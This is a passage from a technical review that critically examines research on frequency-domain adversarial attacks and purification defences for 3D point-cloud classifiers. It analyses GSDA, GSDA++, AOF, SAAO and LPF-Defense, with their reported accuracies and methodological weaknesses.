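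To answer that, one would have to compare an attack with a perturbation that has no preference for any frequency. Independent random shifts serve this purpose, since each band's average share of their energy is simply its share of the 1,024 frequencies:

| Frequencies counted | Used by | Share of an even perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| All above the lowest 32 | Hu and colleagues, middle and high | 96.9% |
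| All above the lowest 100 | Miao and colleagues, high; Liu, Hu and Li, middle and high | 90.2% |
| All above the lowest 256 | Hu and colleagues, high | 75.0% |
| All above the lowest 400 | Liu, Hu and Li, high | 60.9% |

An attack with 85% of its energy above the lowest 100 frequencies would still have a larger share of its energy in those low frequencies than random noise would.

### Relative change in spherical harmonics

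Naderi and colleagues did measure real attacks. For each spherical-harmonic coefficient they computed the average relative change

Dis_c(l, m) = (1/N) Σ |c′ₗₘ − cₗₘ| / |cₗₘ|, summed over N test clouds,

where cₗₘ is the coefficient of the clean cloud and c′ₗₘ that of the attacked one. They applied it to three attacks on ModelNet40. Two are Xiang and colleagues' attacks in the Carlini-Wagner form, one shifting points under an l2 penalty and the other adding 512 points under a Chamfer penalty. The third deletes the 100 points that matter most to the network, five at a time.

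Naderi and colleagues plot the results as a triangle with the lowest frequencies at the top. Under all three attacks, the top 20 rows changed little. They conclude that attacks mainly modify the middle and high frequencies, and they take 20 as the approximate cut-off for their filter.

The division by cₗₘ undermines this conclusion. Suppose a clean shape has a coefficient of 2 at degree 2 and one of 0.02 at degree 25, and an attack changes both by 0.01. The relative changes are 0.005 and 0.5, so the higher degree appears a hundred times more disturbed. For any perturbation that affects all coefficients equally, Dis_c is proportional to 1/|cₗₘ|. The triangle would then show the inverse of the clean shapes' spectrum, and sensor noise would produce nearly the same triangle. Naderi and colleagues say they normalised the differences so that the plots would work for different attacks. This may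 help the display, but it removes the information needed to tell where the perturbation's energy lies.

Averaging ratios is also unreliable when a coefficient is close to zero. If a perfectly round bottle is aligned with the polar axis, all its coefficients with m ≠ 0 would be zero, but sampling the surface at 1,024 points leaves small residues. Dividing by such a residue can give a very large ratio at any degree, and a few of these objects could dominate the average for that coefficient.

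Some of the change may also come from how the points sample the surface rather than from the attack's effect on the shape. Adding or deleting points changes which point supplies the radius in a grid direction, even if every point lies on the surface. Two clean samples of the same chair would probably also differ mostly in fine detail. A fairer test would report |c′ₗₘ − cₗₘ| without the division and repeat the measurement for random jitter and for a fresh sample of the clean object.

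Dis_c is still useful for deciding what to filter. If an attack changes a coefficient by half its value, that coefficient no longer carries much reliable information about the object, so discarding it loses little. This justifies a low-pass filter even against an evenly spread perturbation. Keeping only the lowest 100 GFT frequencies would remove about 90% of such a perturbation's energy and, by Liu, Hu and Li's figures, about a quarter of the shape's. This reasoning holds only if the shape's energy is mostly at low frequencies and the attacker doesn't concentrate the perturbation on the frequencies the filter keeps.

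### Recognition from low-frequency shapes

Whether networks can recognise an object from its low frequencies is easier to test. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting 3D Adversarial Attacks with Attacking On Frequency*, kept only the first m GFT patterns of each cloud. If Vₘ is the matrix whose columns are those patterns, the x coordinates become

x_low = Vₘ Vₘᵀ x

and likewise for y and z. They gave the resulting clouds to four trained networks, including PointConv, which applies a form of convolution to points. The table shows accuracy on the ModelNet40 training set.

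| Network | Lowest 50 | Lowest 100 | Lowest 200 | All frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 92.9% | 96.5% | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| PointNet++ | 82.9% | 89.4% | 92.2% | 99.8% |
| DGCNN | 76.3% | 88.5% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| PointConv | 84.2% | 93.7% | 95.7% | 99.8% |

Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small and conclude that low frequencies play the major role in recognition. That description is fair for PointNet, but DGCNN goes from no errors to misclassifying nearly a quarter of the shapes with 50 frequencies and 8% with 200. DGCNN may lose more accuracy because it uses differences between neighbouring points, which smoothing changes a great deal.

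These are also shapes the networks were trained on. On the test set, each of the four networks classifies only about 90% of shapes correctly even with every frequency present, and unfamiliar objects may be harder to recognise from an outline.

By a rough estimate, the displacement in the experiment was also ten times as long as the average one Xiang and colleagues needed to fool PointNet. A cloud's total energy is the sum of the squared distances of its points from the centre. If the mean squared distance is 0.3, the total for 1,024 points is about 307. In Hu and colleagues' airplane, roughly 3% of the energy lay above the lowest 256 frequencies. Removing 3% of 307 gives a displacement of length √9.2, or about 3.0. The 3% comes from a single airplane, but Liu, Hu and Li's energy figures would make the displacement longer.

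PointNet therefore tolerates a very large high-frequency change that isn't designed to fool it. Being high-frequency is not enough to make a perturbation harmful, so an attack's effect must depend on its particular direction. The table also doesn't show that networks ignore fine detail, because setting the high frequencies to zero is only one specific change, and an attacker can set them to whatever values do the most damage.

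The same paper gives evidence that attacks do not need high frequencies, at least against three of the four networks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues built an attack that optimises only the m lowest-frequency patterns of the displacement. They tried values of m from 10 to 1,024, with each coordinate's displacement capped at 0.18, and found that m had little effect on the success rate except against DGCNN. That cap is generous, but they still call the success rate satisfactory with a cap of 0.04 and m = 100.

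### Visibility as a reason for high frequencies

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PWAVEP*, argue that attackers favour high frequencies because changes there are harder to see. They measure visibility with the earth mover's distance (EMD). To compute it, one pairs every point in one cloud with a different point in the other so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible, and that smallest average is the EMD. For a displacement along one axis they derive the bound

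EMD(P, P′) ≤ (√|E| / N) · √( Σ Δ̂ₖ² / λₖ ), summed over k = 2, …, N

where |E| is the number of links in the graph, N the number of points, Δ̂ₖ the displacement's coefficient at frequency k and λₖ the eigenvalue. Since λₖ is in the denominator, the same energy contributes less to the bound at a high frequency. Their bound on the Chamfer distance, 2‖Δ‖²/N, contains no frequency at all.

To check this numerically, they divided the spectrum into ten bands, put a perturbation of length 2 into each band in turn, and measured the Chamfer distance and EMD from the original cloud. The Chamfer distance stayed nearly constant across the bands, while the EMD fell clearly as the frequency rose.

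The derivation mistakenly treats Δᵢ, the distance that point i has moved, as an amount of material at that point that has to travel along the links. The resulting bound fails even for two linked points that are 1 apart. If one moves up and the other down by a small distance h, the best pairing matches each point with its own starting position, so the EMD is h. In the formula, |E| = 1, N = 2, λ₂ = 2 and the coefficient is √2 · h, which gives an upper bound of h/2, half the true distance.

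The numerical test used a large perturbation. If every point moves less than half the distance to its nearest neighbour, the EMD pairs each point with its own original and equals the average shift, whatever the frequency. A perturbation of length 2 spread evenly over 1,024 points moves each by 0.0625, more than the average distance of 0.055 between neighbours on a sphere of radius 1. Points then move past one another, and pairings with a smaller average distance become possible, presumably more often at high frequencies, where neighbours move in different directions.

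The EMD is also smaller when the displacement is concentrated on a few points. A single point that moves by 2 adds 2/1024, or about 0.002, compared with up to 0.0625 for an even spread. If the highest-frequency patterns are concentrated on fewer points, as can happen on irregular graphs, that alone would lower the EMD, and the test does not separate these effects.

Existing attacks don't necessarily favour high-frequency changes, even if these are harder to see. An attacker gains from moving to high frequencies only if the attack's distance measure treats frequencies differently. Most of the attacks in the previous section limit an l2 norm, a Chamfer distance or something similar. The l2 norm treats all frequencies alike, and the Chamfer distance nearly does too, by Li and colleagues' own measurement.

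Some penalties do. The attack that Liu, Hu and Li propose adds the term

‖P_low − P′_low‖

to its loss, where both clouds keep only their lowest 400 frequencies. Because the same patterns U serve for both clouds, this is exactly the length of the displacement's first 400 coefficients. Minimising it pushes the perturbation towards the upper 624 frequencies, whatever the network is sensitive to. Finding such an attack in the high band afterwards would say little about the network.

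The curvature term in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* and Tsai and colleagues' penalty on isolated points should have the opposite effect, favouring smoother changes, because both discourage roughness. The spectrum of an attack therefore depends on the penalty as well as the network, so two attacks on the same network could have quite different spectra.

Li and colleagues prefer wavelets, which separate changes by location as well as by frequency, to a plain GFT filter. They argue that adversarial changes are often confined to small regions, and that the GFT spreads the energy of a local change across the entire spectrum. The GFT does this on average, as the example of lifting one point out of three showed, but such spreading counts against their own claim that adversarial perturbations are concentrated at high frequencies. They cite the good results of a simple low-pass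 filter as further support for that claim, but such a filter would also remove most of an evenly spread perturbation.

### The networks' sensitivity to each band

One way to avoid the influence of penalties is to leave out the finished attack and examine the network's gradient. Miao and colleagues do this in their Fourier study. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the points of a clean cloud, the matrix G of the previous section, and transform it with the cloud's own patterns:

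Ĝ = UᵀG

The paper averages the result over the three axes and normalises it. The sum of the first 100 squared coefficients is the network's low-frequency sensitivity, and the sum of the other 924 is its high-frequency sensitivity. The paper calls G the Jacobian matrix.

This measurement also applies to attacks, although Miao and colleagues use it for another purpose. The best single step under an l2 budget is a multiple of G, so the share of Ĝ's energy in a band, taken over all three axes, equals the share of a one-step attack's energy in that band. For a network equally sensitive to all frequencies, the lowest 100 would hold 9.8% of the energy. Comparing that figure with the measured share, first for one step and then for PGD with an l2 budget, would test the assumption using attacks that have no penalty on visible change. None of the measurements described here includes that comparison.

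Miao and colleagues instead related sensitivity to common corruptions, using ModelNet-C, a version of the ModelNet40 test set with seven kinds of corruption at five severity levels: jitter, rotation, scaling, and dropping or adding points across the object or in one area. For each kind, they averaged the size of the coefficients of C(P) − P, where C(P) is the corrupted cloud. Jitter had much more power at high frequencies, while rotation and scaling were concentrated at low ones.

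Scaling a cloud P by a factor s displaces it by (s − 1)P, whose coefficients are (s − 1)P̂, so the corruption's energy is distributed across frequencies in the same way as the shape's. Rotation about the centre gives a similar result because it mixes the three axes but not the frequencies. Jitter should be even across the spectrum, and it probably stands out at high frequencies because shapes, and therefore the displacements caused by scaling and rotating them, have so little energy there.

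They then compared eight networks: PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN, RSCNN, PAConv, PCT, GDANet and CurveNet. Networks more sensitive to high frequencies tended to be less accurate under high-frequency corruptions, and the same held for low frequencies.

Eight networks are very few for a correlation. If the measured value were −0.8, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.96 to −0.22, so the true relationship could be almost perfect or quite weak. Miao and colleagues report no error bars. The networks also differ in many ways besides sensitivity, such as how they group neighbours and combine features, and any of these differences could affect both quantities.

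A single unusual network can also have a large influence. Miao and colleagues list accuracies by corruption for four of the eight, all with ordinary training:

| Network | Jitter | Rotation | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 79.7% | 59.1% | 88.1% |
| DGCNN | 68.4% | 78.5% | 90.6% |
| PCT | 72.5% | 77.6% | 91.8% |
| GDANet | 73.5% | 78.9% | 92.2% |

PointNet is the best of the four under jitter and by far the worst under rotation. The other three are within 1.3 percentage points of one another under rotation, so any trend under rotation would depend heavily on PointNet.

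The normalisation also matters, but Miao and colleagues do not give a formula for it. If it makes the total energy 1, the two sensitivities always add up to 1 and amount to a single measurement. If it preserves the overall size of the gradient, the measure also depends on confidence, because the loss gradient shrinks as the probability of the correct category approaches 1. With everything else equal, a network that gives the correct category a probability of 99% has a gradient about a tenth as large as one that gives it 90%, and would look less sensitive at every frequency.

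Most importantly, the correlation concerns corruptions, and networks can rank differently under attack. PointNet beats DGCNN by 11 percentage points under jitter, but in Jung and colleagues' experiments PGD left PointNet with 11.7% accuracy and DGCNN with 30.6%. Accuracy under jitter depends on how a network responds when points move in typical directions, whereas an attacker looks for the worst direction.

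## Attacks carried out on frequency coefficients

Several attacks since 2022 perturb GFT coefficients instead of coordinates. One favours high frequencies to keep the perturbation hard to see, and another uses low frequencies so that the perturbation also fools other networks. Restricting an attack to one frequency band directly tests whether a classifier can be fooled by changes in that band.

### GSDA

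Hu and colleagues named their method the graph spectral domain attack (GSDA). It starts from the clean cloud's coefficients P̂ = UᵀP and repeats three steps 500 times:

1. Add a perturbation Δ̂ to the coefficients and rebuild the cloud, P′ = U(P̂ + Δ̂).
2. Give P′ to the network and compute the loss.
3. Follow the gradient of the loss with respect to Δ̂ to improve the perturbation.

For a target category t, the loss is

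−log pₜ(P′) + β · ( 5 · Chamfer + 0.5 · Hausdorff )

where pₜ is the probability that the network gives to the target. The two distances penalise visible change, and a ten-round search sets β.

GSDA also limits each coefficient's change relative to its clean value, −ε ≤ Δ̂ₖ/P̂ₖ ≤ ε, which allows larger changes at low frequencies, where clean coefficients are large. The success rate approached 100% only at ε = 3, where a coefficient of 0.5 can take any value between −1 and 2. A limit this loose does little to concentrate the changes in any one frequency band.

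GSDA reached its target every time on 250 correctly classified ModelNet40 objects. The average l2 length of the displacement was 0.17 on PointNet, 0.21 on PointNet++ and 0.22 on DGCNN. On PointNet, the average was 0.30 for Xiang and colleagues' attack and 0.44 for the geometry-aware attack.

Working with frequencies probably does not explain the shorter displacement. If G is the gradient for the coordinates, the gradient for the coefficients is UᵀG. A plain gradient step of size α changes the coefficients by −αUᵀG and therefore the points by −αUUᵀG = −αG, which is the step a coordinate attack would take. GSDA's steps differ only because of the loose limit on coefficients and because it uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each variable separately. Adam's first step changes every coefficient by about the same amount, so it spreads energy evenly over the spectrum, regardless of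 how sensitive the network is to each frequency. Running the same loss and optimiser on coordinates would show how much the transform contributes, but Hu and colleagues do not report that comparison.

Their other distances are hard to interpret. The displacement should have the same length in coefficients as in coordinates, yet for PointNet they report 3.45 in coefficients and 0.17 in coordinates. They may have computed the attacked cloud's coefficients from its own graph, in which case the two sets of coefficients refer to different patterns. The Chamfer distance, as they define it, cannot exceed the mean squared shift. A length of 0.17 gives a mean squared shift of about 0.00003, but they report a Chamfer distance of 0.0007. A few very large displacements could in principle produce such an average, but a difference in scale is more likely.

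Hu and colleagues also cleaned the attacked clouds before passing them to PointNet. Random sampling keeps a random subset of the points, and outlier removal deletes the most isolated ones. DUP-Net removes outliers and fills the gaps with new points, while IF-Defense rebuilds the cloud around an estimated surface. The table gives the share of attacks that still succeeded.

| Cleaning method | Xiang and colleagues' attack | Geometry-aware | GSDA |
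|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 22.5% | 67.6% | 81.0% |
| DUP-Net | 15.4% | 59.2% | 69.0% |
| IF-Defense | 13.7% | 38.7% | 50.3% |
| Removing 5% of points as outliers | not reported | 52.6% | 85.4% |
| Removing 20% of points as outliers | not reported | 11.7% | 27.8% |

GSDA survives cleaning better than the other two attacks, although it was not designed with these defences in mind. Hu and colleagues attribute this to lower noise in the rebuilt points. Their explanation is plausible because most of these defences look for stray points, which the Hausdorff penalty discourages, but a coordinate attack with the same penalty might do equally well.

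### GSDA++ and the protection of low frequencies

In GSDA++, Liu, Hu and Li multiply the coefficients instead of adding to them:

P̂′ₖ = wₖ · ( h₀ + h₁λₖ + … + h₄λₖ⁴ ) · P̂ₖ

Here λₖ is the frequency, and the attack learns the weights wₖ and the five numbers h. The same multiplier applies to x, y and z, so 1,024 multipliers control all 3,072 coefficients. If a pattern has the coefficients (0.4, 0, 0.1), the attack can double them to (0.8, 0, 0.2) but cannot give the pattern any y component. The polynomial adds no new perturbations, because wₖ alone can produce any multiplier, but it can change the path the optimiser takes. Even with one multiplier shared across x, y and z, GSDA++ reached its target on every test object for five networks.

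GSDA++ also penalises changes to the lowest 400 frequencies. Adding this penalty shortened the average displacement by 16% to 23%, for example from 0.20 to 0.15 on PointNet. A shorter displacement is expected, because the penalty applies directly to part of the l2 length, while the rest of the loss contains the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances but no l2 term. Penalising the upper 624 frequencies instead might also shorten the displacement, so this result does not show that attacking high frequencies is more efficient.

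The experiments on individual bands do not settle the question. Hu and colleagues ran GSDA separately on four bands and show the resulting shapes, which resemble those from their noise test, but they give no success rates. Liu, Hu and Li moved the borders between bands only slightly. When they raised the upper border from the frequency below which 88% of the shape's energy lies to the one for 92%, the Chamfer distance rose from 0.0005 to 0.0009. If that border also sets the protected range, the attack distorted the shape more when it could alter fewer low frequencies. The increase is small, and they describe the results as insensitive to the borders.

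GSDA++ perturbations also withstand scaling and rotation of the cloud better than those of the geometry-aware attack. After random scaling by 0.8 to 1.2, 84% of the GSDA++ attacks on PointNet still worked, compared with 40% for the geometry-aware attack. After random rotation, the figures were 88% and 51%. Liu, Hu and Li attribute this to the neighbour graph, which scaling and rotation leave unchanged. But the classifier receives only the points, not the attacker's graph, so something else must explain the result.

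After adding random noise with a standard deviation of 3% of the object's radius, 86% of the attacks still worked. The noise has a length of about 1.7, eleven times that of the attack, but because its direction is random, its component along the attack's direction is typically only 0.03.

### AOF and transfer to other networks

In the Attack on Frequency (AOF), Liu, Zhang and colleagues perturb the lowest frequencies. They assume that these carry the object features all networks rely on, while higher frequencies carry features specific to one network. If so, a low-frequency perturbation should be more likely to fool a network the attacker has never seen.

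AOF projects the displacement onto the lowest 100 patterns and updates only that part. It minimises

(1 − γ) · f(P′) + γ · f(P′_low),  with f(P′) = max( Z_y(P′) − maxᵢ≠y Zᵢ(P′), −30 )

where y is the correct category, Zᵢ is the score for category i and P′_low is the attacked cloud reduced to its lowest 100 frequencies. (The formula for f in the paper has the opposite sign, which would reward correct answers.) The optimiser continues until a wrong category leads by 30. With γ = 0.25, the attack must mostly fool the network on the full cloud but also gains from fooling it on the smoothed one. AdvPC has a similar second term, with an autoencoder in place of the low-pass filter.

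After each update, AOF clips every coordinate's shift to a cap, which can reintroduce some high-frequency energy. This effect is probably small at the standard cap of 0.18, because raising the cap to 0.45 barely changed the results.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues measured transfer on the full ModelNet40 test set, counting only objects that the receiving network had classified correctly before the attack. PointNet misclassifies about 11% of clean objects. Counting those errors as successes would raise the success rate of Xiang and colleagues' attack, computed on DGCNN, from 0.9% to 11.1% against PointNet. The table gives AdvPC's success rate first and AOF's second.

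| Attack computed on | PointNet | PointNet++ | PointConv | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | – | 30.4% / 57.2% | 13.6% / 36.3% | 14.8% / 29.4% |
| PointNet++ | 4.8% / 7.9% | – | 28.2% / 48.4% | 18.9% / 33.3% |
| PointConv | 5.1% / 6.9% | 34.2% / 50.0% | – | 18.0% / 25.5% |
| DGCNN | 7.4% / 14.0% | 60.0% / 69.6% | 44.5% / 58.4% | – |

AOF does better in all twelve cases, and the average rises from 23% to 36%. For transfer from PointNet to PointNet++, AOF alone reaches 58% and the two methods combined reach 67%, so the autoencoder contributes something beyond the low-pass filter.

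The best evidence that restricting AOF to low frequencies matters comes from varying the number of patterns it may use. Average transfer first rose as the number of patterns increased, then fell, and was lowest when the attack could use all 1,024. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (2025) accordingly attributes better transfer to low-frequency perturbation.

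Other explanations also fit the results. An attack with fewer patterns may need a longer displacement to reach the same lead, and longer displacements tend to transfer better. Liu, Zhang and colleagues do not report how displacement length varies with the number of patterns. The number of patterns may also matter more than their smoothness. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) proposes that confining an attack to any suitably compact set of directions keeps it from overfitting to one network. Repeating AOF with 100 middle or high frequencies, at equal displacement length, would separate these explanations.

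Targeted AOF attacks computed on DGCNN made the other networks choose the intended category in only 2% to 4% of cases, about the same as the kNN attack, so the effect that transfers is fairly unspecific. Low-frequency changes bend the whole object, and part of AOF's success may come simply from making shapes harder to recognise. Comparing AOF with random low-frequency deformations of the same length would test this.

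Liu, Zhang and colleagues measured the spectra of some finished perturbations. Perturbations computed on PointNet had a larger share of low frequencies than those computed on PointNet++ or DGCNN, which they suggest may be why attacks transfer poorly to PointNet. This measurement bears more directly on which frequencies attackers prefer than the relative changes that Naderi and colleagues plotted. However, Liu, Zhang and colleagues do not name the attack that produced the perturbations or compare the spectra with an even spread across frequencies.

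### SAAO and later attacks

*Improving the Transferability of 3D Point Cloud Attack via Spectral-aware Admix* (Hu, Liu and Hu, 2024) adapts Admix, a method for attacking image classifiers. An attacker using Admix blends the image with images from other categories, computes the gradient for each blend and follows the average. Averaging over many blends should make the gradient depend less on the details of one network. The paper's version, SAAO, blends the GFT coefficients of point clouds. At the lowest 32 frequencies, it gives the attacked cloud a weight of 0.9 and the other object at most 0.1, which preserves the cloud's outline. At all higher frequencies, the weights are 0.25 and at most 0.75. A short trial run then selects the objects whose blends give gradients closest in direction to that of the unblended cloud.

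Coefficients from clouds with different graphs are not comparable, so adding a lamp's coefficients to a chair's does not make the chair more lamp-like in any clear sense. This weakens Hu, Liu and Hu's argument for blending coefficients, which is that coefficients, unlike points, have a natural order. Blending may work more like adding noise with a realistic spectrum, which could still help the attack generalise.

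The reported transfer rates are high. Attacks computed on PointNet fooled DGCNN in 64.3% of cases, or 45.9% without the selection step, compared with 14.6% for AdvPC. The comparison does not include AOF. No test used equal weights at all frequencies, so the contribution of the frequency-dependent blending is unknown.

*Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (2025) uses the GFT for a different kind of attack, a backdoor, in which the attacker alters some of the training data so that the network learns to respond to a hidden trigger. The method selects small patches of a cloud, adds one optimised set of changes to the GFT coefficients of each patch and converts the coefficients back into points. The attack's success shows that a network can learn to associate such a pattern with a category, but it provides little evidence about which frequencies an ordinarily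 trained network depends on.

### Comparing the bands

The table compares the four attacks. The AOF length comes from tests by Liu, Hu and Li, and the other figures come from each attack's own paper.

| Attack | Frequencies it favours | Average l2 length on PointNet | PointNet to PointNet++ | DGCNN to PointNet++ | DGCNN to PointNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSDA | No strong preference | 0.17 | 11.5% | 84.5% | 32.3% |
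| GSDA++ | Above the lowest 400 | 0.15 | 15.3% | 84.8% | 33.7% |
| AOF | Lowest 100 | 0.41 | 57.2% | 69.6% | 14.0% |
| SAAO | Unclear | 0.16 | 82.8% | 79.3% | 61.5% |

These transfer rates come from different test objects and a mixture of targeted and untargeted attacks, so small differences between them are not meaningful. Papers can also report very different rates for the same attack. For AdvPC transferred from DGCNN to PointNet at a cap of 0.18, *Topo-ADV* (2026) reports 19.6%, while Liu, Zhang and colleagues report 7.4%.

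Still, the table does not support a simple rule that low frequencies transfer and high ones do not. AOF transfers far better than GSDA++ when the attacker uses PointNet, but worse when the attacker uses DGCNN. GSDA++ pushes GSDA's perturbation towards high frequencies, yet it transferred at least as well as GSDA in all six pairings of PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN. GSDA++ also changed the form of the perturbation, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of frequency, but it suggests that an attack can transfer without relying on low frequencies.

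Results against cleaning defences depend just as much on the setting. In Liu, Hu and Li's mainly targeted tests on PointNet, 38% of AOF attacks and 70% of GSDA++ attacks succeeded despite DUP-Net. In the untargeted tests by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 75% of AOF attacks succeeded against the same defence.

GSDA++ scored better than AOF on every distance measure that Liu, Hu and Li used to judge visibility. However, its displacements are much shorter, and length and smoothness have separate effects. On DGCNN, AOF changed local curvature by 0.162 with a displacement of 0.46, while GSDA++ changed it by 0.096 with a displacement of 0.17. Per unit of displacement, AOF changed curvature about a third less, which agrees with the noise tests on separate bands. The papers judge visibility by pictures and distances, so finding out which kind of change people notice first would require a test with viewers.

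Restricting an attack to low frequencies lengthens its displacements even if the network is equally sensitive to all frequencies, so AOF's longer displacements do not show that networks are insensitive to low ones. If a band contains a share s of the energy of the loss gradient G, the best displacement of length B within that band raises the loss by B · √s · ‖G‖ to first order. It must therefore be 1/√s times as long as the best unrestricted displacement to have the same effect. For a network equally sensitive to all frequencies, the lowest 100 contain 9.8% of the energy, so the displacement must be 3.2 times as long. AOF's displacements were 2.1 to 2.4 times as long as GSDA's on PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN. The two attacks use different losses and penalties, so this ratio does not measure sensitivity, but it is no larger than the restriction alone would explain.

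The same calculation limits what AOF's success can prove. That success shows that harmful perturbations are not confined to high frequencies, and that a defence that leaves the lowest 100 frequencies untouched cannot remove them all. But any other set of 100 patterns would also contain about a tenth of the energy of an evenly spread gradient, and an attack confined to it would probably succeed with a similar displacement. Even if the low band had only 1% of the gradient's energy, a displacement ten times the unrestricted length, or about 1.7 on PointNet, would be enough. AOF's cap of 0.18 per coordinate allows a length of up to 10, so an attack can succeed in a band that an unrestricted attacker would hardly use.

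Finding the preferred band would require comparing the shortest successful displacement in each of several bands with equal numbers of patterns, using the same loss and optimiser. None of these papers reports that experiment.

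## Trials of filtering and cleaning the input

A defender rarely knows which frequencies an attacker will use, but can alter every point cloud before classification to try to damage the perturbation more than the shape. Researchers call this purification. The earliest methods use only the positions of the points, and they serve as baselines in papers on frequency-based defences.

### Cleaning without frequencies

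The simplest method is random sampling, which removes points without trying to identify suspicious ones. In *DUP-Net*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2018) keep each point with probability 1/2, while Naderi and colleagues drop 500 of the 1,024 points. Random sampling can only work against attacks that depend on the exact set of points the attacker chose.

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) computes the average distance dᵢ from each point to its k nearest neighbours, then the mean d̄ and standard deviation σ of these values over the whole cloud, and deletes every point with

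dᵢ > d̄ + α · σ

Naderi and colleagues set k = 2 and α = 1.1. If the distances were normally distributed, about 14% of points would exceed the resulting threshold even in a clean cloud.

The threshold depends on the cloud itself, so an attacker can influence it. Suppose the distances average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01, which puts the threshold at 0.061. A single stray point with dᵢ = 1 raises it to about 0.085. SOR still deletes that point but now keeps others it would have removed. An attacker can also keep the distances small, as Tsai and colleagues' kNN attack does by penalising the average squared distance to a point's neighbours, which is nearly the quantity SOR measures.

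DUP-Net, which Zhou and colleagues proposed, applies SOR and then fills the gaps with PU-Net, a network trained to make sparse clouds denser. PU-Net's training loss rewards points close to the true surface and penalises points that clump together. Zhou and colleagues found that PU-Net worked on ModelNet40 even when they trained it on 60 models from another collection. On PointNet, their best defence stopped 83.8% of Xiang and colleagues' point-shifting attacks and 50.0% of their point-adding attacks under a Hausdorff penalty, but only 9.0% of attacks that dropped 200 points.

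IF-Defense also begins with SOR. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023), a separate network then estimates the object's surface as an implicit function, which gives the position of any location relative to the surface. The method moves the remaining points to fit that surface, while a second loss pushes each point away from its nearest neighbours to space the cloud evenly.

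Zhou and colleagues computed their attacks on the undefended classifier and then cleaned the resulting clouds. They count SOR's lack of a usable gradient as an advantage, but this would matter only against an attacker who tried to compute a gradient through SOR, and they tested no such attacker. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* reports that an attack designed with the defence in mind succeeded against DUP-Net 100% of the time.

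### How LPF-Defense filters a shape

LPF-Defense uses the spherical-harmonic method from the first section. It projects a cloud onto a sphere by recording one radius per grid direction, changes the coefficients cₗₘ and rebuilds the cloud. The change consists of multiplying each coefficient by a Gaussian weight,

wₗ = exp(−l²/2S²).

The parameter S sets the cut-off. At S = 0, only degree 0 remains and every object becomes a sphere. Naderi and colleagues mainly use S = 20, a gentle filter that gives a weight of 0.88 at degree 10, 0.61 at degree 20 and 0.30 at degree 31. If a perturbation changed all the coefficients up to degree 31 by the same amount, this filter would leave about 38% of its energy and shrink its length to 61%.

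A box filter keeps everything up to a chosen degree and removes the rest. This abrupt cut made flat surfaces ripple, and the Gaussian version gave better results. A filter based on a Fourier transform squeezed the points into a narrow skeleton, and networks trained on those shapes did worse than those trained on the spherical-harmonic ones.

The projection itself causes damage when two surfaces lie in the same direction. In a bookcase, for example, one grid direction may pick up a shelf at radius 0.3 while the next picks up the side panel at 0.8. The radius function jumps back and forth, although both surfaces are smooth. A low-pass filter averages these jumps as if they were fine detail, which can put points at a radius of about 0.55, where there is no surface. Objects that a single radius per direction describes well, such as bottles, should suffer much less. Naderi and colleagues do not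 measure this loss or report accuracy by category.

The filter changes only a point's distance from the centre, so it also cannot correct a shift at right angles to the radius, which moves the rebuilt point to a different grid direction.

The defence changes the training as well as the input. LPF1 is a classifier trained only on filtered shapes, and LPF2 is trained on both filtered and original shapes. At test time, both receive filtered versions of the attacked clouds. For attacks that shift or add points, Naderi and colleagues also apply SOR before the filter.

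### Results for LPF-Defense

Naderi and colleagues ran six attacks on the full ModelNet40 test set. The tables give accuracy for three of them: Shift-L2, which is Xiang and colleagues' point-shifting attack, the kNN attack, and Drop-200, which removes the 200 points that matter most to the network. These are the results for PointNet:

| Defence | Clean | Shift-L2 | kNN | Drop-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
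| None | 88.39% | 0.00% | 8.55% | 33.03% |
| Random sampling | 87.35% | 77.65% | 58.52% | 38.92% |
| SOR | 87.83% | 82.75% | 76.58% | 43.05% |
| DUP-Net | 87.69% | 84.49% | 80.28% | 46.83% |
| IF-Defense | 84.36% | 86.31% | 82.74% | 66.97% |
| LPF1 | 84.87% | 84.97% | 83.59% | 61.16% |
| LPF2 | 91.78% | 86.91% | 86.02% | 68.52% |

LPF2 has the highest accuracy in every column. (According to the paper's text, IF-Defense is 0.9 percentage points more accurate under the kNN attack, but in its table LPF2 leads by 3.3.) Under Shift-L2, however, most of the recovery does not depend on frequencies. Discarding half the points at random raises PointNet's accuracy from 0% to 77.65%, and SOR alone raises it to 82.75%. This is unsurprising for an attack that stops right at the decision boundary. Since LPF2 includes SOR for this attack, the filter and the retraining together add about four percentage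 points to what SOR achieves alone. Naderi and colleagues show pictures of clouds cleaned with the filter alone, but report no accuracy figures for them.

A defender would also have to decide, without knowing the attack, whether to use SOR. The tests use it against attacks that shift or add points but not against attacks that drop them, so the LPF2 row combines results from two versions of the defence.

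Retraining could also explain part of the recovery. Xiang and colleagues' shifted clouds rarely fooled even a second PointNet with different starting weights. If Naderi and colleagues computed the attacks on the original PointNet and then tested a retrained one, an ordinary retrained PointNet might have resisted most of them without a filter. It is unclear which network they used to compute the attacks, because they describe both feeding attacks to the pre-trained classifier and reproducing them for each model.

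After adversarial training on Shift-L2 examples, PointNet scored only 43.28% under Shift-L2, and DGCNN only 13.21%. Like the LPF networks, these networks had new weights, so attacks computed on the originals should mostly have failed. The low scores suggest that Naderi and colleagues recomputed the attacks for the adversarially trained networks, unless training had started from the original weights. If they tested the LPF networks only on the old attacks, the comparison favours those networks. If they used new attacks, they probably still computed them without SOR and the filter. How well LPF-Defense holds up against an attacker who includes both is unknown.

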